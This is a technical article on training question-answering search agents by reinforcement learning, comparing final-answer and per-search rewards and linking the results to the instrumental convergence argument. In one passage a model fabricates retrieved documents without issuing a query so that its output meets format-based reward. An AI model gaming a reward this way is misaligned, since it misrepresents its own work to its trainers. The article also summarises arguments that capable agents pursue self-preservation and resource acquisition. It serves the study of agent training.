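# Rewarding the Final Answer or Each Search: How Research Agents Are Trained, and What Their Searching Shows

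## How search agents are trained and what an instrumental habit would be

A search agent is a language model that answers questions using a search engine. It writes some reasoning, sends a query, and reads the passages that come back, repeating these steps until it writes an answer. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a rule scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the choices that led to high scores more likely.

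Developers of search agents differ over what to reward. An outcome-only reward depends only on the final answer. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way in *Search-R1*, and the agents searched more often as training went on. A step-level reward depends on what a single search round retrieved or changed. StepSearch, another system from 2025, adds step-level rewards for finding the right documents.

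Whether to reward search agents for the final answer or for each search is mostly an engineering dispute, but it touches an old argument in AI safety. The argument is that agents with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same means, such as gathering information. An agent that learns to search without being rewarded for searching itself looks like a small experimental example of this. Whether it is better evidence than an agent rewarded for each search depends on how training affects queries, which this section explains first.

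### One attempt at a two-hop question

Answering a multi-hop question requires facts from several documents, found one after another. Jin and colleagues print a complete attempt, or rollout, at a two-hop question: "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" Their model, trained from the open model Qwen2.5-7B, first wrote that it needed to find the singer. It sent the query "Curious fragrance information" and got back a passage naming Britney Spears. It then sent "Britney Spears birthplace" and got back a passage giving her birthplace as McComb, Mississippi.

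That was enough to answer the question, but the model sent a third query, "McComb, Mississippi location", and read that McComb is a city in Pike County before answering "McComb, Mississippi". A comparison model, trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

The model runs inside a simple software loop. It gets a fixed instruction to reason whenever new information arrives, search if it lacks some knowledge, and put queries and answers between special markers. When the model completes a query, the software pauses generation, sends the query to the search engine, adds the top three passages to the text, and lets the model continue. If the model completes neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line with an instruction to rethink. The rollout ends when the model answers or after four actions, although the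 initial instruction allows unlimited searches.

Jin and colleagues interpret the third query as self-verification. That is a reasonable reading, but the rollout alone does not establish it.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

A raw score is a poor guide for training because it doesn't account for how hard the question was. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better an action or a rollout did than expected, so a correct answer counts for more on a hard question than on an easy one. Training raises the probability of tokens (the words and word-pieces that the model writes) with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The two common methods, PPO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

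*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which uses a learned value function to estimate the expected score. For language models, this is usually a second network that estimates at every token how well the rollout will end. With the settings of Jin and colleagues, and ignoring any penalty for drifting from the original model, a token's advantage is the final score minus the estimate at that point. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 while the model writes its first query and rises to 0.8 after a good passage arrives. If the answer is right and scores 1, the query gets an advantage of 0.7 and the reasoning after the passage gets 0.2. If the answer is wrong and scores 0, the query gets −0.3 and the later reasoning gets −0.8, so the model is penalized more for how it used the good passage than for the query.

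PPO also limits how far one update can go. Let r be the new probability of a token divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. The objective for that token is

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

with ε commonly at 0.2. A token with a positive advantage and a probability of 10% gains nothing from going beyond 12% in that update. The limit matters a good deal in practice: on seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with it and −0.39 without it.

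The value model is expensive, often about as large as the agent itself. It may also be hard to train well when only the last token of a rollout receives a score. For these reasons *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. This method drops the value model and samples a group of G rollouts for the same question instead. The group's own average serves as the expectation:

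$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

If four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one had succeeded, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The success would get an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training therefore reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare.

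Every token the model wrote, including its queries, receives its rollout's advantage. Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved passages from the calculation because the model did not write them. This is a crude way to credit queries. In the group of four, a perfect first query gets −1 if the model later misread the passage and answered wrongly, and a superfluous third query gets +1 if the answer was right. These errors should partly cancel over many groups. If superfluous queries appear equally often in right and wrong rollouts, their positive and negative advantages roughly cancel, but then training does not remove those queries either.

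This is the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of deciding how much each action contributed to the result. Step-level rewards address it by scoring each step separately. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* calls process supervision, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. If the normalised scores are +1 for a good first search, −1 for a redundant second search and +0.5 for the answer, the tokens in those steps get advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 respectively. Training then encourages the first query and discourages the second, even though both belong to the same successful rollout.

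### When every rollout scores the same

GRPO has a second weakness, which is the standard argument for step-level rewards. If all four rollouts score 1, or all four score 0, every score minus the mean is zero, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward then changes nothing in the model, no matter how well or badly the rollouts searched.

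Groups in which every rollout gets the same score are common. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the rollouts are independent, a group of G rollouts has equal scores with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of five, the size Jin and colleagues used with GRPO, this is about 6% when p is 0.5 and about 59% when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the share in *ARBOR* while training search agents of three sizes. When the reward depended only on the answer, 40.7% to 48.0% of groups had equal scores. In roughly 60% of these groups, every rollout was fully correct, so an extra reward there could improve how the agent searches but not whether it gets that question right.

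Their remedy is to have another language model compare a group's rollouts in pairs, using written criteria for good searching, and to add a small score based on the result. The score covers the search process of a whole rollout rather than a single round, but it serves the same purpose. It cut the share of equal groups by 32% to 42%. Compared with plain GRPO, average accuracy as judged by a language model rose by 2.0 to 4.2 points, and the share of exactly matching answers rose by 1.5 to 2.0 points. The exact-match gains are probably more reliable, because the model that judged accuracy also supplied the process scores during training, although Liu and colleagues report the same trend with an independent judge. The extra score also changes the rewards in groups that already had mixed results, so part of the gain may come from those groups.

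Equal scores within a group are not enough reason to reward individual steps, because other methods address them while still rewarding only the final outcome. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for mathematical problems, discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step raised its score on the competition test AIME 2024 from 42 to 50. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this throws away the hard questions, and instead assigns them more rollouts to give a rare success a chance to appear. Discarding groups has worked less well for search agents. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the *DAPO* method finished 0.5 points above plain GRPO with the smallest model and 1.7 points below it with the largest. PPO does not have the problem of equal scores within a group, because its expected score comes from the value model rather than from the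 other rollouts.

### How researchers score answers, and on which questions

Exact match (EM) is the share of questions whose final answer equals the reference answer. For a single rollout it is simply 1 or 0. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

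If the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67 and its exact match (EM) score is 0. "Houston" gets 0 on both F1 and EM. Using F1 as the reward separates near misses from complete failures, but it also rewards answers that are only partly right.

Four question sets recur in the experiments. One is *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), for which crowd workers wrote 112,779 questions, each about a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs. The workers also marked the sentences that support the answer. The two paragraphs are the question's gold documents, meaning that the dataset marks them as containing the evidence. Many questions involve a bridge entity, which one must identify before finding the answer. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, one must first identify Thom Yorke,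 whom the question doesn't name. Other questions compare two people or things, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant by the number of NBA teams they played for.

A question labeled two-hop does not always need two searches. Yang and colleagues themselves set apart 18,089 HotpotQA training questions as mostly single-hop. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports a manual check of 100 HotpotQA bridge questions and their accompanying paragraphs, in which only 27% of the questions needed multi-hop reasoning. The share is probably higher for an agent that searches all of Wikipedia. Some questions had a shortcut only because just one person in the accompanying paragraphs fitted the description, and Wikipedia has many more candidates. Still, anyone who counts a second search as necessary because the dataset lists two gold documents will sometimes be wrong.

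2WikiMultihopQA is larger, and its questions are more formulaic. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated 192,606 questions from templates, using Wikipedia and the database Wikidata. Some questions don't mention the intermediate step. For example, a question about Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather does not mention his mother, but the agent has to find her first.

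Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) designed *MuSiQue* to prevent shortcuts. They reason that a model which gets each step right with probability p can answer a k-hop question by completing every step with probability of at most pᵏ, which is only 0.41 for p = 0.8 and four hops. Guessing from the last step alone does not get harder as the chain grows, so longer questions favor shortcuts unless they are designed to prevent them. They therefore built about 25,000 questions by chaining simple ones, and kept a chain only if trained models failed on a later link without the answer to the earlier one. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" leads through Belfast and Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. *ConRAG* (2026) reports that the validation set has 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions. Each question comes with its sub-questions, their answers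 and a supporting paragraph per hop, which makes it easier to reward individual searches.

Bamboogle, from Press and colleagues' *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), is a set of 125 two-hop questions written by hand. Each question is worth 0.8 percentage points, so small differences in score mean little.

### Why information counts as a means to almost any end

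Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals, unless their designers counteract these tendencies. Nick Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include self-preservation, resource acquisition and cognitive enhancement. He expects agents to value many kinds of information as part of cognitive enhancement.

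Information has an unusually clean argument behind it. I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free information cannot lower the expected utility of an ideal decision-maker. Write U(a) for the utility of an action a, and e for what the agent might observe. Then

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_e\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]\big]$$

The left side is the highest value the agent can expect if it acts now, and the right side is the highest it can expect if it looks first. The inequality holds because an agent that has looked can still do whatever it would have done anyway. Suppose an agent gives one candidate answer a 60% chance of being right and another a 40% chance, and a correct answer is worth 1. Answering at once has an expected value of 0.6. A search that always reveals the truth and carries no penalty raises this to 1, a gain of 0.4. A search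 with no penalty whose result could never change the agent's choice leaves it at 0.6. If searching does carry a penalty, it is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds that penalty.

A search agent under an outcome-only reward is fairly close to the free case, since an extra query doesn't reduce its reward and only uses up one of its few actions. It is much further from the ideal decision-maker, because an irrelevant passage can make a language model give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have been right. Jin and colleagues found lower average scores with five passages per query than with three.

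Omohundro and Bostrom describe agents that pursue means because those means serve their goals, but PPO and GRPO do not require a model to choose its searches this way. They make queries more probable when queries have tended to precede correct answers. The resulting model could weigh whether it needs to search, or it could search whenever a text looks like a question.

### Instrumental gathering, habit and drive

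So searching that looks the same from outside may have at least three different things behind it.

An agent gathers information instrumentally when it does so because it helps, and stops when it doesn't. For example, a traveller looks at the departure board to find her platform, but walks past it if a colleague she trusts has already told her the platform.

A habit is information gathering that continues in familiar situations after it has stopped helping. For example, a man who checked the traffic report every morning when he drove to work keeps checking it for weeks after he switches to the train. He doesn't think of it on holiday, when he is away from the kitchen and radio that usually prompt him.

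An agent with a drive gathers information for its own sake, even in new situations and when doing so hurts its performance on the task. Someone who reads every label in every museum, even in cities new to her, and misses her train as a result has something like a drive. Omohundro uses the word differently. Most of his "drives" are means to other goals and would count as instrumental in the terms used here.

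An instrumental habit of searching would be one that the agent learned because searching led to correct answers, and that is now settled enough to continue even where searching no longer does. Saying that an agent has this habit is a weaker claim than saying it wants information, and a different claim from saying it searches sensibly.

A count of searches cannot distinguish these explanations. An agent that averages three searches per question might need all three, might have settled into a routine of three, or might search until the software stops it. A rising count during training is little help, because early gains from useful searching would raise it in every case. The third query about McComb may likewise have been a check that the model would skip if it were more confident in its answer, a routine left over from questions that did need three searches, or gathering information for its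 own sake. To find out, one would have to change the situation, for instance by penalizing further searches or making them useless, and see whether the agent stops searching.

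## Search-R1, trained on the final answer alone

Search-R1, released in March 2025, is a good case for studying an instrumental habit because the model searched more during training even though its reward depended only on the final answer. Three other groups trained similar agents that spring, with small differences in the reward, the prompt and the starting model. Comparing the four helps separate the effects of the reward from those of the prompt and starting model. All four groups used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards, so larger models might behave differently.

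### The training set-up

The model writes its reasoning, queries and answer between markers labelled "think", "search" and "answer", and the software inserts the retrieved passages between markers labelled "information". The reward is the exact-match score of the text between the answer markers. Jin and colleagues gave no separate reward for using the markers correctly, because their model already did so reliably.

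This reward can penalize good searches. In one rollout printed in the paper, the question was about the title of Weezer's debut album. The trained model searched once and got a passage about the self-titled record often called "The Blue Album". It noted that name in its reasoning but answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the rollout failed. During training, such a failure would count against the query even though it found the right passage, which is an example of the credit assignment problem.

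When Jin and colleagues included the retrieved passages in the calculation instead of leaving them out, the average score of their main 7-billion-parameter model fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. Including them adjusts how readily the model writes encyclopedia text, which has little to do with searching well.

Search-R1 started from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. Each size comes as a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruct model, trained further to follow instructions. The training questions came from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, whose questions usually need only one search. The search engine covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

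### What the training achieved

The table gives average exact match, in percent, over three single-hop question sets and the four multi-hop sets described earlier. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches once, using the question as the query, and puts the passages it finds in the prompt.

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no search | 13.4 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
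| RAG | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, from the base model | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1, from the base model | 30.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Search-R1, from the instruct model | 32.5 | 38.5 | 43.3 |

Jin and colleagues report relative improvements over RAG of 41% at 7B and 20% at 3B. These figures are for the better of two starting models at each size. With the other starting model, the improvements are about 27% at 7B and 12% at 3B.

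The comparison with reinforcement learning without search is more useful here, because those models trained on the same questions and lacked only the search engine. Among models trained from the base version, access to search added 7.4 points at 3B, 15.5 at 7B and 12.2 at 14B. So rollouts that used the search engine well had a real advantage that training could reinforce.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the main result closely in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*. They repeated the 7B experiment with the original instructions and got an average of 40.3%, compared with the original 43.1%. Since two runs of the same experiment can differ this much, a difference of two or three points between systems is weak evidence that one is better.

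### How the amount of searching changed

Jin and colleagues tracked the 7B base model during training. Over roughly the first 100 steps, its responses became much shorter while the reward rose slightly. The researchers think the model was dropping filler words and adapting to the task. After that, response length and reward both rose substantially, and the number of valid searches grew.

These curves provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Response length includes the retrieved passages, which can add up to 500 tokens per search, so the responses are longer largely because of the extra searches. The count of valid searches also mixes learning to search more often with learning to write the search markers correctly. If "valid" means that the software could run the query, a model that starts out getting the markers wrong will raise its count by fixing them, even if it tries to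 search no more often than before.

In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that searching increased more steadily, with the average number of searches per rollout rising throughout training. They used GRPO to train base and instruct models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 20,000 MuSiQue questions. Every MuSiQue question needs at least two hops, so repeated searching could help more than in the Search-R1 mixture. The reward was the answer's F1 score, or 0.1 if the F1 score was zero but the rollout followed the required format. As described, the format check covers the markers and the final answer box and does not require a search.

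Text length and searching need to be measured separately, as Chen and colleagues' 32B models show. The models' own text, not counting retrieved passages, became shorter for about 20 steps and grew again only after about step 60, even though their searches were increasing. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models at first wrote out what they already knew, and turned to searching once the reward favoured it.

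In *ZEROSEARCH* (2025), Sun, Qiao and colleagues saved on search fees by having another language model write the passages during training. They estimate that a typical run of 64,000 queries would have cost $587 through a commercial search service, against $71 for their largest simulator. The simulator gets the question, the correct answer and an instruction to write either useful or useless passages. The probability of useless passages at step i of m is

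$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m}-1}{b-1}\,(p_e-p_s)$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities and b is 4. For the Llama-3.2-3B models this means 25% at the start, 33% halfway through and 50% at the end.

With the base version of that model, the number of interaction turns fell sharply at first, then rose sharply together with the reward and levelled off. Sun and colleagues attribute the fall to redundant early turns, which the model took because it did not yet know how to call the search engine. The fall is compatible with the rise in valid searches in Search-R1, since a turn with a botched query would count as a turn but not as a valid search.

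The simulator also made searching unusually likely to lead to a reward, even though the reward included no bonus for searching itself. In the examples that Sun and colleagues examined, useful passages consistently contained the correct answer, so early in training a well-formed query had perhaps a three in four chance of returning it.

### What the prompt and earlier training supplied

Jin and colleagues require the model to reason but make searching optional: "if you find you lack some knowledge, you can call a search engine". They also let it answer directly once it needs no more outside knowledge.

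Search-R1 limits these instructions to format in order to observe how the model's behaviour develops without pushing it towards a particular strategy. The instructions don't force the model to search, but they name the tool, show how to use it and give a rule for when to use it. That rule, to search when you lack knowledge and stop when you don't, is close to the definition of instrumental gathering. So even if the trained agent searched exactly when it needed to, it might partly be following instructions.

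The other groups also suggested searching in their prompts. Sun and colleagues used almost the same wording, and Chen and colleagues told their models that they could use a Wikipedia search tool "if needed". Xu and colleagues tried a prompt that didn't require explicit reasoning, which raised the 7B average from 40.3% to 42.2%, but it still invited the model to search. Because all of them told their models about the search engine, their results can't show whether a model would have discovered it without being told.

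The suggestion matters because an outcome-only reward can reinforce a search only if some rollout contains one. Search-R1's PPO training ran for 500 steps with batches of 512, or about 256,000 rollouts if each question in a batch gets one attempt. If the untrained model writes a well-formed query in one rollout out of a hundred, about five rollouts per batch contain a search, and training can make searching more common if those rollouts score better. If the chance is one in a million, the whole run will probably not contain any searches. A model that had never seen the markers would search roughly that rarely, but a few lines of instruction are enough to make searches frequent enough for training to reinforce.

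Jin and colleagues found that instruct models began with higher rewards and learned faster than base models, although both reached similar training rewards in the end. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern and attributed the early advantage to instruct models calling the search engine more effectively. The starting model may also affect what kind of searching the agent learns. At 3B parameters, the Search-R1 agent trained from the base model beat RAG by about 5 points on single-hop questions and 2 on multi-hop ones. The agent trained from the instruct model beat RAG by about 10 points on multi-hop questions but did no better on single-hop ones. Perhaps the base model learned to use a single search well, while the instruct model could already follow a chain of steps. But each result may come from a single training run, so the difference could be partly luck.

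*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) later measured more directly how much a model could do before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given 100 HotpotQA bridge questions, with 64 attempts at each and up to five search rounds per attempt. With only a prompt, it answered 77 correctly at least once. After GRPO training on 200 other questions with an exact-match reward, that rose to 81. Each question had its own collection of just ten paragraphs, which are far easier to search than Wikipedia, and with 64 attempts some correct answers will have been guesses or memories. Still, the prompted model could evidently answer many questions designed to need one search after another.

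Zhai and colleagues argue that training extended what the agent could do, since the trained agent solved five questions that the untrained model had never solved and stopped solving only one. This evidence is weak, because if the six differences were coin flips, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Their analysis of how the agent changed is more relevant here. They found that training mainly increased the use of existing strategies that tended to lead to correct answers, and that the improvement came more from how the agent used retrieved passages than from what it searched for.

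*MTA-Agent* (2026) reports a similar starting point for a multimodal search agent. The model already used web search at a rate of 72% before reinforcement learning, which raised the rate to 99%.

### An agent rewarded for its first search

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did reward searching, but only in the first of two training stages. In that stage, on 350 questions, a rollout earned 0.5 for making at least one search and another 0.5 for correct format, whether or not the answer was right. The second stage, on 8,148 questions, dropped the search reward and scored the answer by F1, with a penalty of 2 for incorrect format.

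The reward in R1-Searcher's first training stage depends on whether the model searches, not on its answer, so that stage is not outcome-only in the sense used here, although Song and colleagues call both stages outcome-based. The reward is also much cruder than one for finding the right documents, because a rollout earned the same 0.5 for one pointless search as for eight good ones, the maximum allowed. R1-Searcher is therefore an intermediate case, in which the developers rewarded the model for starting to search, then left the answer reward to determine how often and how well it searched.

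Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct apparently needed the initial reward for searching. When Song and colleagues left out that first stage, the model answered directly without retrieving anything. This is a single observation, reported without a curve or score, but it is important because it means that suggesting a search and rewarding correct answers does not always lead a model to search.

The format penalty may explain it. Suppose searching raises the expected answer score by 0.3 but adds a 20% chance of a format error. The model then gains 0.3 and loses 0.4 on average, so training discourages searching even though it improves the answers. Sun and colleagues used no format penalty, and their smaller Llama model learned to search without an initial reward for searching. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the simulated search engine, so this comparison only makes the explanation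 plausible.

Song and colleagues also found that in some rollouts the model invented retrieved documents without issuing a query, so they changed the format rules to forbid this. These rollouts looked as if they included a search, but the model had not gathered any information. This is a risk whenever part of the reward depends on the output's format.

Xu and colleagues later used a milder incentive to search. Training on F1 alone had led their 7B model to stop giving answers, so they subtracted 0.1 from the reward for rollouts without an answer and another 0.1 for rollouts without a search. Average exact match rose from 39.1% to 42.9%. Because they introduced both penalties together, it is unclear whether the penalty for not searching contributed to the gain.

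### Why the agents searched more

The simplest explanation for the rise in searches in Search-R1 is that rollouts with searches more often ended in correct answers, so training made searching more likely. The curves alone don't establish this, since searches and reward could rise together for separate reasons. The large gap between models trained with and without a search engine is better evidence. Song and colleagues found that the model searched less when they replaced the hardest training questions with easier ones, as we would expect if the model learned to search to the extent that searching increased its reward.

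But this explanation accounts for only part of the searching. Xu and colleagues trained the 7B model with three algorithms. On single-hop questions, the agent trained with PPO averaged 1.96 searches, while the one trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, averaged 1.02. Both answered 52.0% of the questions correctly. The PPO agent averaged between 1.9 and about 2.0 searches on all seven question sets, single-hop and multi-hop alike. An average can hide variation between questions, but this looks more like routinely searching twice than stopping when more searching no longer helps.

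The printed rollouts from Search-R1 include similar cases. When asked for a profession shared by Chris Jericho and Gary Barlow, the agent had "musician" in its notes for both men after two searches, but searched twice more before giving that answer. In another, it sent the same query about a film twice in a row and got the same passage back. Jin and colleagues chose these examples, so the examples don't show how common such searches are.

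Search-R1 supports a fairly modest conclusion. Its developers suggested searching and showed the model how to do it, and the answer reward then made searching more frequent because it often led to correct answers. The agent learned to search without a direct reward for searching, but it did not have to discover that searching would help it reach its goal.

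## What happened when retrieval was rewarded or made useless

Search-R1's training curves don't show whether the agent searched more because searching was useful. Experiments that change the reward or the search engine are better evidence. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, two months after Search-R1, which had the same lead author. They used the same training questions and copy of Wikipedia as Search-R1. In one experiment they added a bonus for retrieving the answer, and in another they replaced the search engine with worse ones, including one that returned random passages.

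### A reward for correct format

Search-R1 had no reward for using the markers correctly. The follow-up added one, and the retrieval experiment builds on it. A wrong answer earns a fixed amount λ if the format is correct and 0 if it is broken. A right answer earns 1 if the format is correct and 1 − λ if it is broken. Jin and colleagues set λ to 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B models.

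The format check is a short program that tests whether the markers come in the right order with no stray text between them. It doesn't require a search, since reasoning followed directly by an answer passes. Like R1-Searcher's format penalty, it may slightly discourage searching.

The format reward raised average exact match in five of six comparisons that started from a base model, but in only three of six that started from an instruct model. Jin and colleagues also picked the best of four values of λ for each model size, which favours the versions with the reward. Still, some gains are too large to dismiss, such as the 3B base model's rise from 30.3% to 38.9% when trained with PPO. Nearly all of that improvement was on multi-hop questions, where its average rose from about 17% to 31%, compared with about 48% to 50% on single-hop questions. This makes sense if the smaller model had trouble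 reliably writing well-formed queries, since multi-hop questions need more than one.

### A bonus for retrieving the answer

The retrieval bonus was 0.1. A rollout earned it if the final answer was wrong, the format was correct and the text of the reference answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved passages. This gives five cases:

| Final answer | Format | Answer in passages | Reward, 3B | Reward, 7B |
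|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Yes or no | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Broken | Yes or no | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Correct | Yes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Correct | No | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | Broken | Yes or no | 0 | 0 |

The next table shows average exact match, in percent, over the seven question sets. All the agents started from base models and received the format reward, so each comparison isolates the effect of the bonus.

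| Model and algorithm | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3B, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7B, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

The bonus did not help. It is less clear whether it did harm, because two runs of the same Search-R1 experiment have differed by almost three points. Only the 4.9-point drop with the 3B model is clearly larger than that.

Jin and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 0.5, and larger bonuses gave worse results. This may have more to do with how the bonus is given than with rewarding retrieval itself. Only wrong answers receive the bonus, so with a bonus of 0.5, a 7B rollout that has retrieved the answer would receive 0.9 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. Reading the passage correctly then adds only 0.1 to the reward, compared with 0.6 without the bonus.

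Jin and colleagues suggest that the answer reward already teaches the agent to write good queries, because a search that finds relevant information makes a correct answer more likely. As an invented example, suppose a 7B agent answers correctly 70% of the time when it has retrieved the answer and 25% of the time when it hasn't, always in the correct format. The rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 0.6, so retrieving the answer already raises the average reward by 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. The bonus applies only to the 30% of cases where the agent still answers wrongly, so it adds 0.03.

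This reasoning is weaker for GRPO when every rollout in a group is wrong. The bonus is then the only difference in reward between correctly formatted rollouts, and GRPO scales it up. If two of five wrong rollouts retrieved the answer, the rewards at 7B are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the advantages are about +1.22 for the two and −0.82 for the others. An extra reward should help most in these groups, yet the GRPO averages barely moved.

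Jin and colleagues also suggest that the bonus may have led the agents away from better ways of searching. The bonus is a poor measure of progress on multi-hop questions. In the perfume example, the first search found a passage the agent needed, naming Britney Spears, but it would not earn the bonus because it doesn't contain "McComb, Mississippi". A passage can also contain the answer's text by accident, especially when the answer is a common word.

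Others doubt that the answer reward is enough to teach good searching. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) reports that agents trained this way sometimes answer from memory when a question needs a search, repeat the same query, or write invalid queries. Rollouts with these faults retrieved less of the evidence and had lower exact-match scores. But hard questions could cause both the repeated queries and the wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't establish that the faults caused the worse results.

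### Crediting the search that found the answer

The bonus applied to the whole rollout, so GRPO also credited useless queries and the wrong answer. The experiment therefore doesn't test a reward for each search round, which StepSearch uses. *InfoAgent* (2025) reports a similar result. It gave failed rollouts a bonus based on how many of the required entities they had found, and increasing the bonus's weight did not improve the results. The paper notes the same weakness, that the step that found an entity got no clear credit for it.

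Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, tested whether it matters which tokens get the credit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on 14,000 generated questions, using F1 as the answer reward. One of their signals, close to the one above, was whether a search retrieved a passage containing the answer for the first time in the rollout. In one version, this added 0.25 to the reward of the whole rollout. In another, they compared searches at the same point in different rollouts and changed the advantage of only the query's own tokens. As a control, they shuffled these query credits between rollouts, which kept the total the same but often gave the credit to the wrong query.

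| Credit for retrieving the answer | Average F1 | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 39.2 |
| To the whole rollout | 52.7 | 41.3 |
| To the query that retrieved it | 53.5 | 41.8 |
| To queries, but shuffled | 50.4 | 38.8 |

In the shuffled control, the most informative row, credit often went to the wrong query and brought no gain, so the benefit of query credit depended on matching it to the right search. Its advantage over a whole-rollout bonus is less certain because the difference is only half a point on exact match. These results also come from a single small model, and Huang and colleagues used the same question sets to guide development decisions.

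Their whole-rollout bonus helped a little, whereas the earlier bonus did not, possibly because right answers could also earn the whole-rollout bonus. A right answer was therefore still worth a full point more than a wrong one. The two experiments also used different models and training questions.

Rewarding retrieval need not make an agent search excessively. When a related reward credited queries for finding the passages needed at each step, the share of required evidence that the agent found rose from 27.5% to 32.0% on a separate set of questions, while the average number of searches rose only from 2.45 to 2.55. The agent mostly learned to write better queries.

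Another option is to reward the agent for extracting the answer from what it retrieved. In *Search and Refine During Think* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes notes after each search, and a rollout with a wrong answer earns 0.1 if those notes contain the right one. This raised average exact match from 37.6% to 40.5% for a 3B base model and from 36.0% to 39.6% for the instruct version. The bonus was the same size as in the experiment that found no benefit, but the agent had to pick out the answer as well as retrieve it. However, the bonus depends only on the notes, so an agent could also earn it by writing down an answer it remembered.

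### Four search engines

In the second experiment, Jin and colleagues trained the 7B base model with PPO and varied only the search engine. The first engine returned random passages. The second used BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The other two used E5, a dense retriever, which turns queries and passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looks for the closest matches. One searched exactly, and the other used a faster approximation.

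The reward in this experiment almost certainly depended only on the final answer, because the settings list no format reward and the scores with exact E5 are almost identical to those of the earlier agent trained on answers alone. Recall in the table measures how well each engine retrieves relevant passages.

| Search engine | Recall (%) | Exact match (%) | Searching during training |
|---|---|---|---|
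| Random passages | 0.0 | 24.1 | Soon stopped |
| BM25 | 17.6 | 35.2 | Kept increasing |
| E5, approximate | 26.1 | 37.9 | Moderate |
| E5, exact | 30.4 | 43.0 | Moderate |

Printed rollouts illustrate the difference. In one, the question was which Hells Angel stabbed an audience member at a 1969 rock concert. The agent trained with random passages didn't search, confused the concert with Woodstock and answered "Manson". The BM25 agent searched three times, but its last two queries were nearly the same and returned the same irrelevant passage about the Rolling Stones. It then gave a wrong name. The E5 agent searched once, found a passage about the killing at Altamont and correctly answered "Alan Passaro".

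It may seem odd that the agent searched most with a mediocre engine, but this is what one would expect if searching depends on how much another search would add. Suppose each search has an independent chance s of finding the answer. The third search helps only if the first two failed, so it adds

$$s(1-s)^2$$

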